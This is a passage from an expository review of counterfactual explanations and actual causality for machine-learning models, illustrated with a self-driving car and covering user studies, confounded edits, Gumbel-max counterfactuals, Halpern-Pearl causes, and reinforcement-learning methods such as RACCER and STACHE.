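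*CEL* concludes that no method is best at everything and that users should choose one to suit their purpose. It includes neither an exact solver nor growing spheres, so it can't show how far the closest edits in the table are from the true minimum. An exact search could probably have measured that distance for the linear models and small networks *CEL* uses.

### Whether the metrics match what people think

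A benchmark can rank methods by distance or sparsity without having anyone read the explanations. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (March 2026) compared seven automated metrics with ratings from 167 people recruited online. The explanations concerned whether a mushroom was edible, a person's obesity level, and whether a patient had heart disease.

The researchers used CEGP, which steers its search towards typical members of the target class, to explain an ensemble of decision trees. CEGP found a valid edit for fewer than half of the 1,625 mushrooms and for 25 of the 60 heart patients. The researchers picked 85 of the valid edits to cover a wide range of metric scores. Participants each saw 12 of these in tables showing the original beside the edited version, with the changed features highlighted, and rated whether the prediction seemed accurate and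 whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings, and the researchers averaged the five answers into one quality score.

Three of the metrics were the number of changed features, the L1 distance, and the distance to the nearest training examples. The others were:

- diversity, meaning how unrelated the changed features are to one another
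- an oracle score, which is high if a second model agrees with the new decision
- a trust score, which compares the distance to the target class with the distance to the nearest other class
- completeness, the share of the model's most important features, by a standard importance measure, that the edit changes.

Across the 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with quality ($r=0.31$), accounting for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. Results for the individual data sets conflicted. The number of changes, the distance and two other metrics correlated negatively with several ratings in the mushroom data ($-0.38$ to $-0.64$). Diversity, trust and completeness correlated positively in the obesity data ($0.37$ to $0.52$). No correlations were significant in the heart disease data.

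The researchers interpret the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, but this depends on how they coded the answers. On the printed scale, 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 means "definitely no", and the paper does not mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, a negative correlation means that people preferred edits with more changes, and the one significant overall result means that they thought less of edits with high trust scores. Understandability had the lowest average rating of the five, at 1.87. That would be odd on a reversed scale, since the tables were simple, which suggests that the researchers may have kept the printed scale. The strength of the correlations is the same either way, so the finding that the metrics are weak guides still holds, but the direction of each preference is uncertain.

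Combining metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model and tested each model on explanations not used to fit it. On average, even the best kind, a random forest, predicted ratings less accurately than guessing the mean. Its best result for satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations used three metrics and explained 33% of the variation. With 127 combinations and only 25 explanations, one result of that size could easily be luck.

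With 25 to 30 explanations per data set, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Participants also often disagreed, which weakens the correlation between their average rating and any metric. A larger study might find that some metrics correlate modestly with people's judgements, but it would be surprising if the correlation were strong enough for a metric to replace those judgements.

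*CEL*'s rankings by distance or sparsity therefore don't show which explanations people will find better. The participants judged how an explanation seemed to them, and nobody tested whether it helped them predict the model's next decision. Distance and sparsity still matter for some purposes. An edit that moves only one pedestrian might seem to a lay reader to lack detail, yet it may be what an engineer needs.

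## What a changed decision shows about its cause

Suppose the engineer moves the pedestrian two metres back and the car holds its speed. She wants to conclude that his position was a reason for the braking. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The edit changed only the pedestrian's position.
2. Everything else that could affect the decision stayed the same, including any random numbers the software draws.
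3. The car braked in the original scene and held its speed in the edited one.
4. So the pedestrian's position made a difference to this decision.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because it is only that the decision would have been different with the pedestrian further back. Lawyers call this the but-for test. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) distinguishes actual causality, which concerns particular events, from type causality, which covers general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The engineer's conclusion is about actual causality because it applies to one scene. She can't yet infer from it how the car responds to pedestrians in general.

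The engineer can check the third premise by running the model on both scenes. Nobody can do the same with a patient's treatment, because we observe only one of the two outcomes we want to compare. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. This problem doesn't arise with a trained model, so Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, treat the model itself as the causal model. The first two premises are harder to establish.

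### Edits that change more than intended

Moving the pedestrian back may uncover a speed-limit sign that he was blocking. If the car then holds its speed, the sign could be the reason. The edit is confounded, and rerunning the model would not reveal this.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, classify edits to video-game screens by what they change:

| Kind of edit | Pixels | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
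|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adversarial noise |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Teleporting the player to a new position |

A fat-hand edit is meant to test one thing but also alters something else that matters. For example, teleporting the player to change its distance from one enemy also changes its distance from every other enemy. An edit's classification depends on the question, because the same edit can preserve one concept and alter another. The table has no row for the edit our engineer wants, which changes one concept and leaves the other relevant ones unchanged. The table's columns would not distinguish that edit from a fat-hand one.

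Atrey and colleagues examined how well researchers had tested their explanations of game-playing agents. From a set of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, the researchers treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three claims, and for one of these the evidence was just more saliency maps from further runs. They tested only the other two by changing something in the picture.

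Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations. They used ToyBox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly. The game redraws the whole screen after each edit, so the picture stays consistent.

The first test concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel without closing it. The highlighting became weaker when they shifted the bricks left and stronger when they shifted them right. Shifting the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. Because the highlighting depended heavily on location, it is poor evidence that the agent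 had learned about tunnels in general. The agent may still have aimed at tunnels, since the researchers measured the highlighting and not where the agent sent the ball.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps often highlight the displayed score as strongly as the player. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four edits changed the total reward over the first 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early, but the highlighting stayed close to the original pattern. The correlation between the changes in reward and highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was significant for only one edit.

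This is reasonable evidence that the displayed score affected how the agent played, but not that the agent used it as a guide. A score that jumps at random is unlike anything in training, and any equally strange change to the screen might have made the agent play worse.

The third test examined the explanation that the agent watches for nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of Amidar and compared each enemy's distance from the player with how strongly the map highlighted it. They then moved the enemies and measured the highlighting again. They report no real relationship in either case, but in the recorded frames, one of the five enemies showed a modest and highly significant correlation, with stronger highlighting when that enemy was closer to the player ($r=-0.275$). After they moved that enemy, the estimated slope was about the same ($-0.011$ against $-0.008$) but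 no longer significant. Judging from the published correlations and significance levels, they had only about 130 measurements per enemy in the second case, so the experiment was too imprecise to rule out the weak effect in the recorded frames, although it does count against a strong one.

### Control edits

It's often impossible to change only one feature of an input, especially in text. Reber and colleagues study reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. To measure how much a reward model favours positive sentiment, they ask another language model to rewrite each text with the opposite sentiment and change nothing else. But the rewriter also tends to correct typos. It also makes one review incoherent, because the reviewer now calls a film the best but still says that giving it a 2 instead of a 1 was an act of kindness.

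Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. Suppose a negative review with typos gets a reward of 2, and its positive rewrite, which has no typos, gets 5. Comparing these two would suggest that sentiment is worth 3 points. Rewriting the positive version back into a negative one produces a negative review without typos, which gets 4. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 1 point for sentiment, and the other 2 points came from correcting the typos.

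Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the right average under two conditions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the reward whatever the review's sentiment. The method would fail if the rewriter made negative reviews longer and positive ones shorter, or if the reward model penalised typos only in positive reviews. The proof shows that the method can work in some situations, and Reber and colleagues do not claim that every rewriter meets the conditions.

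An easier check for the driving scene is a control edit, in which the engineer leaves the pedestrian in place and moves a litter bin two metres. If the car's decision changes just as readily, her first result may show only that the car was close to its decision boundary and that almost any disturbance would have changed its decision.

A control has to match the edit it is compared with. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) added noise to the internal features of an image model that the researchers believed to be important, and then added the same amount of noise to the same number of random features. At one noise level, the first change increased the model's prediction error by 1.45 to 3.40, and the second by less than 0.006. The amount of noise therefore cannot explain the difference. A stricter control would also use random features that were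 as active as the important ones, since noise in a feature that the model barely uses is unlikely to have much effect.

### Randomness

The second premise can fail even if the edit is perfect. Many policies assign a probability to each action and then sample one action from those probabilities. Suppose the car brakes with probability 70% and otherwise holds its speed. If the engineer runs the unedited scene twice, the two decisions will differ 42% of the time, so a single changed decision is very weak evidence that the edit mattered.

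The simplest solution is to compare probabilities. If the edit lowers the probability of braking from 70% to 50%, the pedestrian's position made a difference of 20 percentage points, whichever action the car took. An engineer who can read the probabilities from the model needs only one run per scene. If she can see only the actions, 100 runs of each scene would let her estimate the difference with a margin of error of about 13 points.

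Sometimes she wants to know about a particular run. The car braked yesterday, and she asks whether it would have braked on that occasion with the pedestrian further back. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) points out that this differs from asking what the model does after an edit, because the original and the counterfactual must share the same random noise. One way to arrange this is the Gumbel-max trick, which draws a random number $g_i$ from a Gumbel distribution for each action and picks

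$$a=\arg\max_i\,(\log p_i+g_i)$$

This method selects each action with exactly its probability $p_i$ and keeps the randomness in the numbers $g_i$, which a program can store. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies it to student writing. The program records the $g_i$, edits the language model's input, and reuses the same $g_i$ with the new probabilities. If nobody recorded the $g_i$, the program can draw values that would have produced the observed text.

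Rerunning the unedited scene with replayed noise always gives the same action. The edit that lowers the probability of braking to 50% would cause about 29% of the runs that braked to hold speed instead, and no run would switch the other way.

When there are more than two actions, the answer depends on how the program turns random numbers into choices. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for braking, 30% for holding speed and 20% for swerving. A common method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths, in that order, and draws one number. A draw of 0.75 falls in the second segment, so the car holds its speed. Now suppose an edit removes any chance of braking, leaving 60% for holding speed and 40% for swerving. The same 0.75 now falls in the segment for swerving, so the car swerves, even though the edit doubled the probability of holding speed. The Gumbel-max trick prevents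 this because it has a property that *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls counterfactual stability, which means that a different choice can replace the original one only if the original became less likely relative to it.

Stability is desirable, but it doesn't show what a given program would have done. If the driving software used the interval method, the car would have swerved. The engineer should replay the sampler the software used. If she can't, she should treat the Gumbel-max answer as an assumption.

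Memory causes a similar problem. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated edits to the scene if the agent has a memory, since the agent may remember earlier edits. The engineer has to restore the agent's internal state as well as the scene before each new edit.

### Two obstacles that would each stop the car

A decision might change for the wrong reason, as discussed above. It is also a mistake to conclude that a feature was irrelevant because changing it did not change the decision.

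Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, describe a car that wants to turn left at a T-junction but has to wait for two approaching vehicles. If an engineer removes only one vehicle, the car still waits for the other, so the decision is overdetermined. Removing one object at a time, as some earlier driving studies did, would suggest that neither vehicle mattered. Lusvarghi and colleagues call the two vehicles confounders, but they define a confounder as something that creates a spurious association, and here each vehicle hides the other's effect.

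Their alternative is to begin with an empty road and add one object at a time. They tested this with Autoware, an open-source driving system that plans the car's path for the next five seconds. They record the planned position every tenth of a second, which gives $K=50$ positions, and measure an object's relevance as the average distance between the path planned with the object, $p_n$, and the path planned on the empty road, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

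$$\mathrm{ADE}_n=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert p_{\text{ref}}(k)-p_n(k)\rVert_2$$

At the T-junction, each vehicle on its own makes the car wait, so both count as relevant. In another scene, a vehicle that crossed the car's path shifted the plan by 6.1 metres on average. A vehicle that stopped to give way had no effect, although human annotators of an earlier data set would have marked it as important. Lusvarghi and colleagues conclude that their measure is more accurate than human labels. It is certainly a better guide to what the planner responded to. But they gave the planner each vehicle's true future path, so its input already showed that this one would stop, whereas the annotators were judging whether the vehicle could pose a danger.

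Adding objects one at a time misses the opposite kind of case, in which objects change the decision only in combination. Suppose two vans are parked on opposite sides of a narrow street. The car can pass either one without changing course, but it has to stop if both are there. Adding either van to the empty street changes nothing, so this method would classify both as irrelevant. Yet removing either one from the full scene would let the car through.

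| Rule | Remove one object from the full scene | Add one object to the empty scene |
|---|---|---|
| Either object is enough to stop the car | Still stops | Stops |
| The car stops only if both are present | Goes | Still goes |

Removing an object tests whether it was necessary for the decision, given everything else in the scene. Adding the object to an empty road tests whether it is sufficient on its own. An engineer who runs both tests can tell the two rules apart and would miss only features that matter in more complicated combinations.

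Lusvarghi and colleagues leave the objects' influence on one another to future work, but it already affects their data. The simulator computes each vehicle's path in the full scene, and the program then copies that path into the empty scene. A vehicle that slowed down for a cyclist in the full scene will still slow down in the empty one, where there is no cyclist, so its behavior may be incoherent.

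### Measuring interactions

When features interact, the effect of one depends on the others. The T-junction and the parked vans are extreme examples, but the same thing happens with decisions that vary by degree. Suppose the car brakes at 2 m/s² for a pedestrian on a dry road, at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian on a wet road, and not at all if there is no pedestrian. Removing the pedestrian from the wet scene reduces the braking by 3, while adding him to the dry scene increases it by 2. Both figures are correct. The interaction is the difference between what the two features do together and the sum of what they do separately:

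$$I=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

The first number in each bracket is 1 if the pedestrian is present, and the second is 1 if the road is wet. The result is $3-2-0+0=1$, so the wet road adds 1 m/s² to the effect of the pedestrian. If we count stopping as 1 and going as 0, the interaction is $-1$ for the two vehicles at the junction and $+1$ for the two vans.

Testing every combination of objects is impractical when there are many. Autoware takes about 0.16 seconds to plan a path, so testing all 1,024 combinations of ten objects would take under three minutes. Testing every combination of the 30 objects that a car's sensors may detect in busy traffic would take more than five years.

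Mothilal and Tan instead measure necessity and sufficiency as frequencies over many changes to the input. For a feature $X$, they ask how often the decision changes when only $X$ changes, and how often it stays the same when $X$ keeps its value and the other features vary:

$$\alpha=\Pr(\text{decision changes}\mid\text{only }X\text{ changes})\qquad \beta=\Pr(\text{decision stays}\mid X\text{ fixed, others vary})$$

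They used these ideas to check LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that rank features by importance. LIME fits a simple linear model around the input, and SHAP averages a feature's contribution over combinations of the others. The tests covered 200 people from each of three data sets on income and credit. On German Credit, changing one of the three top-ranked features alone produced the requested counterfactuals less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the 17 other features together succeeded almost every time. Holding a top feature constant rarely prevented a counterfactual, so the top features were mostly neither necessary nor sufficient.

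The comparison of one feature with 17 is uneven, and the measure of necessity makes it more so. In some tests Mothilal and Tan asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per person, but changing a single yes-or-no feature can produce only one. The low sufficiency scores are stronger evidence, since they show that the search could usually change the decision without changing the top-ranked feature. The engineer therefore can't tell from a feature's high rank what will happen if she changes it.

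### Actual causes

People would normally say that both vehicles at the T-junction made the car wait, although it fails the but-for test for each. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an actual cause in a way that allows for this. Their example is a forest fire started by two arsonists, either of whose matches would have burned down the whole forest. In simplified form, a set of facts $X$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

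- Both $X$ and the outcome really occurred.
- There is some way of setting other variables so that the outcome depends on $X$. These settings must not disturb the process by which $X$ produced the outcome.
- No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

To test whether the first vehicle is a cause of the car's waiting, the engineer imagines the scene without the second vehicle. In that scene, the car waits if the first vehicle is there and turns if it is not, so the first vehicle is a cause. The same reasoning shows that the second vehicle is also a cause.

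Halpern later tightened the second condition so that other variables may be held only at their actual values. Under this definition, the two vehicles together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Halpern considers this an advantage because the definition now distinguishes fires that need both matches from fires that need only one.

If a model is only a function of separate input features, the causes under Halpern's later definition are exactly the irreducible sets described earlier, which contain no unnecessary member. A search for irreducible sets is therefore a search for actual causes. At the T-junction, it would return the pair of vehicles, which an engineer who changed only one object at a time would miss.

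The definitions can identify a different cause than input edits do when the order of events inside the program matters. In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. We call Suzy's throw the cause even though the bottle would have broken anyway. In a model that records only who threw, the two children have the same role. Halpern adds variables for whose rock hit and holds fixed the fact that Billy's did not. The bottle then does not break if Suzy doesn't throw.

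Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give an example closer to machine learning. A bank rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. It refuses Alice, who has bad credit. If she were a man, the bank would check her credit and refuse her, and if she had good credit, it would still refuse her as a woman. Neither edit changes the decision, but her gender was the cause because the bank never looked at her credit. The formal definition also identifies gender as the cause if one holds fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check.

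A second bank could check credit first, reject everyone who fails, and then reject the remaining women. Both banks lend only to men with good credit, so they give the same answer to every possible applicant. But at the second bank, Alice's credit caused her rejection. An auditor can't distinguish the two banks by editing inputs, and would need the program's code or a record of which checks it ran. Similarly, if one module of a driving system stops the car for a pedestrian before another can stop it for a van, an engineer needs the log to tell which one caused the stop.

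Halpern and Pearl accept that the verdict about cause depends on which variables the causal model includes, and argue that the debate should be about which model best represents the situation. That is sensible for a forest fire. There is less choice of model for software because the code determines which checks came first, although a large neural network may have no distinct checks to record.

Exact definitions of actual causality also take a lot of work to apply and give only yes-or-no answers. One graded measure, which Urbaniak and colleagues credit to Chockler and Halpern, assigns a feature responsibility of $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other features that must be changed before the decision depends on that feature. Each vehicle at the T-junction gets ½. If there were five vehicles, each enough to stop the car on its own, each would get ⅕.

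Urbaniak and colleagues propose a different score. Their program samples many choices of which variables to change and which to hold at their actual values, then averages how strongly these choices show that the feature was necessary and sufficient. The score agreed with the exact definition in all ten checks on a small artificial model. When the program could not hold variables fixed, it wrongly ranked Alice's credit above her gender. The method can miss a dependency that appears under only a few rare choices, and it requires a causal model that includes the internal steps.

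An actual cause may also not help someone who wants a different decision. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) notes that actual causes, unlike counterfactual explanations, do not guide people to actions that would change the output under the same conditions. The first vehicle was a cause of the waiting, or part of one, but the car would still have waited if that vehicle had turned off.

### From one scene to many

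One scene in which the pedestrian's position mattered can refute the claim that the car ignores pedestrians. To establish that the car usually responds to them, the engineer needs many scenes, chosen to resemble the traffic she cares about, and the same control edit in each. Suppose moving the pedestrian changes the decision in 40 of 100 scenes, while moving a litter bin by the same distance changes it in 15. The difference of 25 scenes is better evidence of sensitivity to pedestrians than the 40 alone. Even if the decision stays the same in all of 60 random scenes, it could still change in up to about 5% of such scenes.

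Reber and colleagues contrast their aim with that of Wachter and colleagues in this respect. They are not looking for the smallest edit to one input. They want the average effect of an attribute over many pairs of texts:

$$\mathrm{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

$R$ is the reward, $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the answer with and without the attribute. The average effect for answers that already had the attribute can differ substantially from the average for answers without it, so a report should state which group it covers. The average can also be zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel out, for example if a driving model brakes harder for pedestrians by day and less hard at night.

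*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) applies a targeted edit to many inputs and includes a control. The researchers tested whether a language model used the information about the treatment when it predicted the results of clinical trials from their descriptions. They first swapped the two groups of patients in each description, so that the treatment and its comparator changed places. The predicted effect reversed in 86% of 742 comparisons, compared with only 7% for a simpler model that mostly ignores word order.

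They then replaced the treatment with an unrelated drug, such as the allergy medicine loratadine in trials on heart and metabolic disease. If the language model's predictions depended on what the drug does, the predicted benefit should shrink. It shrank by only 0.035 on average, and by 0.073 in trials against a placebo. The slope was 0.59, which missed the criterion, set in advance, of a slope below 0.5. The earlier swap alone would have suggested that the model understood the treatments well. Together, the two tests suggest that its predictions depended on which group received the treatment but only partly on what the treatment was.

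### The decision and its consequences

All these tests concern what made the model decide as it did. Finding what caused an event in the world requires a model of the environment, as with the counterfactual outcomes discussed earlier. If a lorry runs into the braking car from behind, rerunning the software can show that the pedestrian's position led to the braking, but not that the braking led to the collision.

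The Amidar experiment does not separate these questions. It measured behaviour by total reward, which depends on both the agent's actions and the game's responses over 1,000 steps. The fall in reward shows that the edited score changed something the agent did, but not which decision changed first. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) explicitly studies outcomes. Its algorithms look for probable causes of safety violations in a simulated lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot, among others, so they need a model of the whole system as well as its controller.

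A decision can also change without affecting the outcome. In one of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train still arrives. Similarly, a car may brake for a pedestrian and still reach the next red light before it turns green, so braking doesn't delay its trip.

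## Counterfactual states for a controller

After a driving policy brakes, it chooses again a fraction of a second later, in a state that depends partly on the braking. Most of the controllers in this section were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect as much total reward as it can over a series of them. An engineer can still edit a single state and check whether the action changes, but she also has to consider how the edited state could have arisen and what series of actions the original action belonged to.

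Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, show that a state can look possible but be unreachable. They used FACE, which searches along dense paths of data, to find a chess position in which moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. The position it returned looks much like the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other.

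A position that cannot be reached from the current one may still be ordinary. Pawns never move backwards, so a position with a pawn one square further back cannot follow from the current one, though it may occur in many other games. A player who wants advice needs a position she can reach from the current one, but an explanation of a move can use any edited position that some game could have produced, because the policy might have had to act in it.

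An edit also has to be consistent with the preceding frames. Many image-based controllers receive the last few frames together, because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second and the engineer moves the pedestrian two metres back in the latest frame only. The input now shows a person moving at 20 metres a second, and if the car's action changes, that speed may be the reason. To avoid this, she has to shift him by the same amount in every frame.

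The plausibility measures described earlier need a sample of realistic inputs. A lender has its past applications, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning starts without a data set. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest running the policy and recording the states it visits, though they point out that this misses states the agent would reach only if it had another goal. It also misses states the policy avoids. For example, a car that always stops well short of a crossing will never record being one metre from a pedestrian, which may be the state the engineer most wants to test.

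### Causes outside the current state

Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the usual definition of a counterfactual, in which different features lead to a different action, is too narrow for an agent that acts over time. They allow five kinds of cause, taken from a list by Dazeley and colleagues: the features of the state, the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, outside events, and expectations such as laws and social conventions. The outcome can be an action, a plan or a whole policy. In one of their examples, a passenger wonders why her robot taxi is taking a longer route. The taxi is going to collect someone else, and it would have taken the short route if its goal had been to deliver her first. They expect people will rarely ask why a car changed its steering angle slightly, but may well ask why it took a particular route.

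Whether an engineer can test such a statement depends on where the cause is stored. If the policy receives its current goal as part of its input, she can change the goal like any other feature, or change an event such as a blocked road, and rerun the policy. A preference for speed over safety is usually harder to change because training has built it into the policy's weights. To learn what a more cautious car would have done, she has to train one, and it may also differ from the old car in other ways. Like COUNTERPOL, this method changes the policy instead of the input, so it can't show which features the existing policy's decision depended on.

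### Requiring a reachable state

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, build reachability into the search. Their program looks for a sequence of actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that leads from the present state $s$ to a state $s'$ in which the agent picks the target action $a'$. It scores each sequence on three quantities, all of which should be low:

$$R=n\qquad F=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(a_i\mid s_i)\qquad S=1-\Pr[\pi(s')=a']$$

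Reachability, $R$, is the number of actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Fidelity, $F$, is low if the agent would probably take these actions. The program computes the probabilities $p$ from the agent's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Without $F$, the program might report that the agent would have gone to the door if it had fetched the red key, although it nearly always fetches the blue one. The last quantity, $S$, matters in games of chance, where the same actions can lead to different states. The program replays each sequence ten times and counts how often the agent ends up choosing $a'$.

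The search grows a tree of possible futures from $s$ for 300 rounds, exploring both branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely tried. It then discards every state in which the agent does not choose $a'$ and returns the remaining state with the best weighted sum of the three scores. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this requires access to the environment's dynamics, which in practice means a simulator.

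Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, a generative network designed for images. In one test, an agent on a five-by-five grid has to line up with a dragon and shoot it, but trees and walls may block the shot. RACCER returned nothing in 123 of 500 cases, but every state it did return obeyed the rules of the game and changed the action as requested. Of the states GANterfactual-RL generated, 76% obeyed the rules and 58% changed the action. RACCER's perfect scores follow from its design, since it moves only by legal actions and discards the failures.

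In 80 of those 123 cases, a well-trained agent would never choose the target action. For instance, if the dragon stands in the rightmost column, the agent never needs to move left. Gajcin and Dusparic regard such cases as impossible and count only the other 43 as failures. But in this example, the agent didn't go left simply because the dragon was on the right. An engineer could demonstrate this by putting the dragon on the left, whereas RACCER can't because none of the agent's actions moves the dragon.

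Requiring a reachable state can also make it harder to isolate a cause. If an engineer asks when the braking car would hold its speed, a search like RACCER's might return the state two seconds later, after the pedestrian has walked on. The car can reach that state easily and very probably will, but by then it has slowed down and the traffic has moved, so the engineer can't tell which difference changed the action. Gajcin and Dusparic acknowledge that RACCER produces what psychologists call prefactual explanations, which describe what could lead to a different decision in the future.

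The RACCER study also tested whether the explanations helped people. Of the 121 participants who passed the attention checks, those who had seen RACCER's examples correctly predicted the agent's action 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had seen the generator's, a statistically significant difference. Participants also chose which of two agents was better at saving cost or at saving time. The RACCER group was right 53% of the time and the other group 59%. That difference was not significant, and both rates are close to guessing. People also didn't rate RACCER's explanations as significantly more actionable, although that is the main purpose of making them reachable. Every participant saw one kind of counterfactual or the other, so the study can't show how much either kind helped compared with none.

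### Searching every nearby state

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) can guarantee that it finds the smallest edit because it does not require reachability. The method applies to games with finitely many states and policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and it needs only the policy's outputs.

The user first describes the state as a list of factors, some numerical and some categorical. In Taxi, a standard test game, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to collect a passenger from one of four coloured landmarks and deliver her to another. Its state has four factors: the taxi's row, the taxi's column, the passenger's location (a landmark or the taxi) and her destination. The distance between two states adds L1 for the numerical factors to L0 for the categorical ones:

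$$d(s,s')=\sum_{j\ \text{numerical}}|s_j-s'_j|+\sum_{j\ \text{categorical}}[s_j\neq s'_j]$$

Moving the taxi from the top row to the bottom counts as a change of 4. Moving the passenger the same distance, from the red landmark to the yellow one, counts as a change of 1 because her location is recorded as a category. If the user recorded her location as coordinates instead, moving her might no longer be the smallest change.

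Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. The *robustness region* of a state $s_0$ contains $s_0$ and every state that can be reached from it by moving between neighbours where the policy chooses the same action as in $s_0$. A *minimal counterfactual state* is a state as close to $s_0$ as possible where the policy chooses a different action.

The program finds both with a breadth-first search. It starts at $s_0$ and puts the neighbours in a queue. It then repeatedly takes the next state from the queue and computes the policy's action there. If the action is the original one, the program adds the state to the region and its unseen neighbours to the back of the queue. If the action is different, the program records the state as a counterfactual and does not search beyond it. Because of the queue, it reaches all the states at distance 1 before any at distance 2.

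This search finds every minimal counterfactual. Suppose the nearest one is at distance 3. Changing one factor by one unit at a time leads from $s_0$ to it through two states, at distances 1 and 2. Both have the same action as $s_0$ because no counterfactual is that close, so they belong to the region and the search passes through them to the counterfactual. This reasoning requires every in-between state to be on the list, even those the game could never produce.

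The work grows with the size of the region. When a region is too large, a shorter version of the program stops once it has checked every state at the distance of the first counterfactual.

### When a small region is right

Elashkin and Grumberg applied this to a Taxi policy at three stages of training. In the state (0,0,0,2), the taxi is at the red landmark, where a passenger is waiting to go to yellow, so it should pick her up. In (0,1,2,1), the taxi is in the top row and the passenger is waiting at yellow, in the bottom row, to go to green.

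| State | Before training | Halfway | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0,2) | 9 states (north, into a wall) | 3 states (pick up) | 3 states (pick up) |
| (0,1,2,1) | – | 1 state (north, the wrong way) | 125 states (south) |

A pickup works only when the taxi and the passenger are in the same place. Changing the taxi's row, its column or the passenger's location should therefore change the action, while changing her destination should make no difference until she is on board. A passenger at red can be going to any of the three other landmarks, so the correct region has three states. The nine states before training all share a pointless action, and no similar rule explains why.

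Driving south is the right move in many more situations. When the taxi is near the top, south is right if the passenger is waiting at either landmark in the bottom row, and sometimes if the passenger is in the top row, because walls force a detour. On the game's standard map, south is on a shortest route in 144 of the 400 states where the task is unfinished, so a region of 125 is about the size to expect from a good policy. Halfway through training, the action was wrong and any single change to the state altered it.

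The size of a region therefore means little unless we know what it should be. A policy that always drove south would have the largest possible region, 500 states, but would never deliver a passenger. Elashkin and Grumberg present as a key finding that regions shrink during training for actions such as pickup and grow for navigation. Their logic is sound, but these Taxi results cover only one state of each kind, and the fall from 9 to 3 is between the regions of two different actions.

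They found a similar contrast in MiniGrid, where an agent in an empty room can turn or move forward to reach a goal. In one state the agent moved forward and the region had 16 states. In another it also moved forward, but the region had only 2 states, and moving the agent by one square made it turn. They conclude that the second decision is brittle.

That conclusion is reasonable, because nothing about an empty room makes one square special. The room has 16 free squares and the goal is in the far corner. An agent facing right or down should keep moving forward until it is level with the goal, so forward is the best move in 24 combinations of position and direction. These combinations are all connected, so even the region of 16 is too small for a perfect agent. An unnecessary turn reduces the reward only slightly, which helps explain why Elashkin and Grumberg could find faults that were not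 visible in the reward curve.

### States that play never produces

Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that their search visits states that may be unreachable. Taxi is small enough to count such states. In 100 of its 500 states, the passenger is waiting at her destination. A ride ends when the taxi delivers her, so only four of these 100 can occur, those in which the taxi has just dropped her off and is still beside her. Excluding the other 96 leaves the 404 reachable states that Elashkin and Grumberg report.

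The pickup state (0,0,0,2) has nine neighbours. One changes the taxi's row, one changes its column, four change the passenger's location and three change her destination. In two of the nine, the passenger is already where she wants to be:

- In (0,0,2,2), she is waiting at yellow and wants to go to yellow. This state never occurs in play. The trained policy's region contains only changes of destination, so this state lies outside it and counts as a minimal counterfactual.
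- In (0,0,0,0), she is at red and wants to go to red. This occurs only when a ride has ended, so the policy never has to act in it.

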